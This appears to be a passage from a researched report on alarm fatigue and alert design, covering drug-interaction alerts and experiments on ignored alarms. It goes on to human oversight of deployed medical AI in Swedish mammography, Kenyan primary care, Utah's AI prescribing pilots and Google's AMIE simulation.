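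Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides among the types of alert with data, but not the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type. The doctors may instead have underestimated how dangerous interactions were. If so, stating the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts. Removing alerts could even do harm by hiding some true ones.

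One proposal is to measure fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. If doctors changed 80% of the truly harmful orders in the first month after an alert was introduced and 50% a year later, with much the same patients and alerts, that would be good evidence of fatigue. If the rate was 50% from the start, the alert was probably never convincing. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it requires somebody to judge which alerts deserved a response.

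### Letting people check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students to test what makes people ignore alarms. Each student operated a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signaled a faulty container, and the student could send it back or let it pass. The system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from about 5% to 82%, so that the red light was correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

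In the first experiment, students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. When 90% of alarms were false, they acted on only about 16% of them by the second half of the session. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This is a severe cry-wolf effect, but ignoring alarms was also the best strategy when most were false, because the experiment penalised acting on a false alarm and ignoring a true one equally.

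Another 16 of the 35 acted on some alarms and ignored others, which can lead to more wrong decisions than ignoring them all. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. Ignoring all of them gives the right decision 70% of the time. Acting on a random 30% gives the right decision only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because the person can't tell which alarms are true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm.

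In the other experiments, students could also check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true, but they had to stop ordering supplies to do this.

| Experiment | Students | Conditions | Main response when 90% of alarms were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No way to check | Ignored them |
| 2 | 80 | Check takes about 8 seconds | Checked them |
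| 3 | 60 | Check takes about 14 seconds | Checked them |
| 4 | 60 | 8-second check, plus an extra task | Ignored them |

The results were very different in the second experiment. None of the 32 students whose alarms were mostly false ignored more than 90% of them, and only two ignored more than half in the second round. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 87% when 90% were true. Those with the more accurate alarm often acted on it without looking, so they fell for more of its mistakes.

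This checking left less time for ordering supplies, and students whose alarms were right half the time or less placed about 19% fewer orders than in the first experiment. They checked more than their pay justified. When 10% of alarms were true, an eight-second check raised the expected score for that alarm by 0.4 points, from 1.6 to 2, while spending that time ordering supplies would have earned roughly 1.2. The students seem to have disliked the idea of missing a faulty container, perhaps because they were imagining a real plant. That reluctance is useful where a miss is much worse than a needless check, as with a dangerous prescription.

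Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference, and only three of the 60 students in the third experiment ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task reduced checking more. In the fourth experiment, students ignored most alarms when 10% were true, though checking was still the most common response when 30% were. Doctors may likewise skip a check when several patients are waiting, even if they use it on a quiet afternoon.

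The participants were students in short sessions, and the check was always right. But the comparison between the first two experiments is still the best evidence here for any remedy, because the only change was that people could check the alarm. It suggests that people ignore many alarms because they can't do anything useful in response. Where no check is possible and a miss would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues recommend a firm rule to respond to every alarm, as airlines already have for the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision.

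### Would several levels of warning help?

An ordinary alarm gives the same warning for a 10% risk and a 90% risk if both pass its threshold, while a likelihood alarm has several levels of warning, depending on how likely the danger is. Suppose the drug software could split its 108 warnings into 18 red ones, six of them justified, and 90 amber ones, three of them justified. A doctor with little time could then check the red warnings first and find two thirds of the harmful orders in a sixth of the warnings.

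Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level alert with student pilots. Its middle level, for near misses, was an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic". The three-level alert gave no general benefit over a two-level one. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels. In the second, pilots were less accurate with three levels when the tracking was difficult. Pilots who already have too much to do may not want another category to interpret.

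Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, had a more positive result with four levels. They compared four alarm systems while people worked on a second task:

- a two-level alarm that sounded readily
- a two-level alarm that sounded only on stronger evidence
- a three-level alarm
- a four-level alarm

People told true problems from false ones better with the four-level alarm than with the two-level alarm that sounded readily. They also did better with the stricter two-level alarm, but not with the three-level one. People using the stricter alarm missed the fewest problems, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did. Presumably they took it more seriously when it sounded.

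Zirk and colleagues had expected that people might simplify a four-level alarm by grouping the lower two levels together and the upper two together. If they do, a designer may as well build a good two-level alarm. Studies may also have found different results on extra levels because they used different comparisons. Wickens and Colcombe's two-level alert was already right most of the time, so there was less for an extra level to improve.

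People can still use finer information. The pilots who saw an icing aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its average. But an extra level, such as "maybe", helps only if people would act on it differently from a "yes" or a "no".

### Making a warning harder to ignore

Hospitals often sort drug alerts by severity, which isn't the same as likelihood, so a red alert might mean that harm is probable, or that it is unlikely but would be fatal. Findings differ on whether sorting helps. In a comparison of hospital inpatient care, doctors complied with alerts more often where the software sorted them (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009, *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*). Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles and found no sign that sorting raised acceptance.

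One reason may be that the levels often require different actions from the doctor. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai during 2024.

| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
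|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The higher alert levels required more of prescribers but probably also covered clearer mistakes, so the stricter requirements probably don't explain the whole difference. Still, about 52,000 of the alerts were reminders of a kind that stopped only 1% of prescriptions, which makes them close to useless. Not every alert should be mandatory, though. Hussain and colleagues note that such hard stops have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

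In Shanghai, doctors' responses also depended heavily on what the alert was about. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray often given to children. Alerts about its dose went from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions they flagged. The sudden increase didn't make doctors ignore the alerts, probably because the problem was specific and easy to correct. But doctors almost never withdrew a prescription flagged only because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis.

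The share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. The decline might reflect fatigue, or doctors might have learned the new dose, so that a larger share of the remaining alerts were ones they had always ignored. Ray and colleagues' measure should distinguish between these explanations, since it would track responses only to alerts that deserved one.

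Sending some alerts to a pharmacist instead of the prescriber was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance in Hussain and colleagues' review. The pharmacist can discard the pointless alerts and call the doctor about the rest. Doctors may also be more willing to take advice from a colleague than from a pop-up. However, the analysis compared different hospitals with different alerts, and only four of the 22 studies involved alerts sent to pharmacists.

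Hussain and colleagues also found that doctors accepted pop-ups less often than other kinds of alert. In a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, however, a pop-up worked better than a passive icon. Both advised doctors to screen a patient for suicide risk, and the pop-up led to screening in 42% of cases, compared with 4% for the icon.

The trial is better evidence on this point than the review, because only the form of the alert differed. People have to notice an alert before they can heed it. But each pop-up interrupts someone, and a hospital that used pop-ups for every alert would soon lose the advantage. It makes more sense to reserve them for the few warnings that are important and likely to be right, and to drop the rest or send them to someone who has time to sort them.

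### From alarms to chatbot caveats

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If an assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers, the odds of an error are 1 to 49. For half of its caveats to be on wrong answers, it must be 49 times as likely to add one to a wrong answer as to a right one. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged in about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, a ratio of 2.2. At that ratio, about 4% of the caveats from an assistant with a 2% error rate would be on wrong answers.

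A standard disclaimer under every reply is worse still. It appears equally often on right and wrong answers, so the ratio is 1 and users lose no information about a given answer by ignoring it.

False alarms affect how much people trust the absence of a warning, and this probably carries over to AI assistants in some form. Kim and colleagues added first-person hedges to both right and wrong answers, and the hedges seemed to make people more careful with unhedged answers too.

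Manzey and colleagues' remedy is promising but harder to copy. Their students could check in eight seconds, get a definite answer and earn money for doing so. A chatbot user who follows a link may have to read several pages and still be unsure, and people open few of the sources beneath AI answers. The closest equivalent is a button in Liao and Sundar's experiment, which showed users whether evidence supported an answer. A caveat that names one doubtful fact and links to the sentence that confirms or refutes it would come closer. Judging by the fourth experiment, busy people will probably check less.

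The 65% and 70% break-even points don't apply to chatbots. They come from aids that mostly gave a simple signal about one kind of event, and they were uncertain even for those aids. A chatbot's reply can contain 20 claims, some much more likely to be right than others.

Hospital override rates are also only an analogy for how often chatbot users ignore caveats. A doctor who overrides an alert has already decided on a drug and is sticking to her own judgement, and she may trust the software too little. A chatbot user who ignores a caveat is instead following the software's answer, and may trust it too much. Fewer false warnings should help with the doctor's distrust, but they may do little for a chatbot user who finds the answer convincing and never had a view of her own.

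An assistant's developer could adapt Ray and colleagues' measure to find out whether users have tired of its caveats or never heeded them. The developer would follow the same users for several months and record how often they check or reject wrong answers that carry a caveat. A steady fall from a high initial rate would suggest fatigue, while a low rate from the first week would mean that the caveats had never worked.

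## What has happened where such systems are in use?

In most of the experiments on warnings and deferral, people worked through cases on a screen, with no patient waiting for the result. Health services now use similar systems on real patients. In Sweden, software has chosen which breast scans get a second radiologist. In Kenya, a language model interrupts clinicians when it detects a serious problem. Utah lets AI systems prescribe some drugs under doctors' review. Google has tested, mostly in simulation, a system in which an AI interviews the patient and a doctor approves the advice.

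The live services involve many more patients than the experiments did. But each changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the hand-over.

### Sweden: one radiologist or two

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

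In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. A radiologist still read every scan, so the AI allocated human attention and did not replace the readers. (Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test an AI in place of one of the two radiologists, and detection was no worse.)

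| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from a systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

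Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because a system could find more cancers at screening and still miss the fast-growing ones. Going by the rates, about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other had interval cancers. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. It was too small to settle whether the 12% reduction was real or due to chance.

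The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation too. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 in the AI group. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but other women may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. Both kinds raise the sensitivity.

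The routing rule also relies heavily on the single reader. In the Norwegian study of different versions of the software, the version used in Sweden was run on past scans and gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to one radiologist.

There is no measurement of how well radiologists read a scan when they know that the AI has rated it low enough for one reader. They might read less carefully, or the AI's marks on the scan might make up for the missing second reader. To find out, researchers could send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second radiologist and count the cancers that only the second one found.

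### Kenya: a check that interrupts only for serious problems

Penda Health runs busy, low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check the officers' notes and decisions as they type.

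The tool responds with one of three colours. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. The clinician keeps the case throughout, and the tool warns her about decisions she has just made so that she can reconsider them.

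Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable changing it. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, in a study that covered nearly 40,000 visits. The model ran silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from graded a sample of the notes. In the main period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

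Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. At first this was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Some clinicians hadn't seen them in time because the system was slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rates compared with their peers'. The share left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

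The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and 13% after this active rollout. A pop-up may get more attention than an icon, as it did in the Vanderbilt trial on suicide-risk screening, but a pop-up alone achieved little at Penda.

The final colour was also informative about the chance of an error.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
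|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The red and yellow warnings were useful, but a clinician who took a green tick as proof that the treatment was right would have been wrong a third of the time.

The model and the graders both judged visits from clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement in error rates could be better record-keeping. The graders also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

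### Did Penda's patients do better?

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. The results make a benefit that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. The researchers estimate that a trial measuring the effect on hospital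 admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought clinicians were justified in only 18 of the 232 cases in which they ignored the advice.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the first study's rollout. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the first study it lasted 16 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13 for those without. Acting on a serious alert takes time, and clinicians may not spend it unless somebody encourages them to.

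Some alerts did change what happened to a patient. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinician credits the tool with helping her detect a baby's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. In the first study, a baby with low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The system didn't yet display red alerts reliably, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

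The trial lacks a comparison of patients' health after red alerts that clinicians saw with patients' health after red alerts that the system hid. Its main result averages patients whose visits raised a serious alert with the many who had nothing seriously wrong with their care, so even a large benefit for the first group could disappear.

### Utah: review that loosens with experience

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Patients who need acne tablets must therefore get them from a human prescriber.

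A physician's part in the other cases shrinks in three stages.

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at that rate, the chance of seeing none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%). After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That evidence may be good enough for prescribing acne creams, but it would be a weak basis for prescribing more dangerous drugs.

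The state's 12-month contract with the company, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. This liability gives the company a financial reason to pass doubtful cases on, which a limit on the number of reviews alone does not. The reports on the pilot date from its launch, so they contain no results.

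In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions, but not for controlled substances, pain medicines, stimulants for attention disorders or injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug (JD Supra, *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*), and the company then samples 10% of cases (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, 10,000 renewals would include about ten harmful ones, and reviewers sampling 10% would see about one of them.

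The early results come from comparing the AI's decisions with those of the supervising clinicians. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far carried between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. This is mildly reassuring, but severity means little without the number of incidents and the number of renewals.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, partly because nobody had consulted the board. It also argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Checking whether each renewal was safe could easily miss this problem, because the old drug may be harmless but still the wrong choice. The state replied that each agreement like the one for this pilot is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely.

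Neither pilot measures what the reviewing physician would have decided without seeing the AI's choice. A doctor who approves 99 prescriptions out of 100 may agree with them or may only be glancing at them. A physician already has to approve each prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients, so the company could test this by hiding the AI's choice in a random half of those cases until the physician has recorded their own. The pilots also need a comparison with similar patients who saw a doctor or went without treatment, since the main argument for them is cheap and quick access.

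### Guardrailed AMIE: the AI asks and a doctor decides

AMIE is a medical chatbot from Google. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that must defer every individual diagnosis and treatment decision. The test was a simulation in which actors played patients in 60 written scenarios.

The AI interviews the patient by text. A second AI component checks each of its messages before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice. The system then writes up the case, with a likely diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads and edits this, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

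Two groups of clinicians, one of less experienced physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same rules. The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the other group. But the comparison probably underrates the clinicians, because they had no training in interviewing by text while withholding advice, which is an unusual way for a doctor to work.

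The reviewing physicians sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Independent physicians judged that editing improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in 22%. The reviewers did correct details that the AI had made up or recalled incorrectly, and they often added tests or more urgent care. Still, the independent physicians approved of the final decision in only half of the scenarios.

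Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The work was tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long. Reviewers also had only the information the AI had asked for. The AI covered 64% of the important warning signs listed for each scenario, more than either human group, but some reviewers wanted to question the patient themselves before deciding.

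In a first study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched each conversation live, and all patients except two (2%) then went to an appointment they had already booked. This shows that the interviews are practical in a clinic, but the study didn't test a hand-over in which a physician approves a plan later without meeting the patient. Whether real patients do as well under that arrangement has not been measured.

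### Did anyone test the hand-over itself?

The Swedish trial tested a whole service, and its results are the strongest of the four on whether to adopt one, because it randomised so many women and counted the cancers that screening missed. But they don't show how much of the benefit came from sending some scans to two readers and how much from the marks on the scans. The randomised trial at Penda also tested a whole service, and the Utah pilots have no comparison group.

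The AMIE simulation came closest to testing the hand-over, because independent physicians graded each case before and after the reviewer's edits. Penda's first study also came close, comparing visits where clinicians could see a red alert with visits where the alert was hidden. Clinicians who could see the alerts made 32% fewer diagnostic errors and 18% fewer treatment errors. The two sets of visits weren't quite alike, though, because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering some alerts. Neither study compared cases clinicians judged with no AI to cases they judged after the AI had deferred, as the respiratory failure experiment did.

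The people who received the systems' output also had quite different amounts of time. Penda's clinicians had a patient in front of them and had to respond during the visit. The reviewers in the AMIE study could choose when to open a case, with no patient waiting in the room. In Sweden, the reduced reading workload could give radiologists more time for difficult scans, but a screening service short of radiologists might use that time to read more scans instead. Utah's physicians should have time for 100 acne patients, but if the $4.99-a-month service became popular, it could bring them far more cases, even if they checked only a weekly sample.
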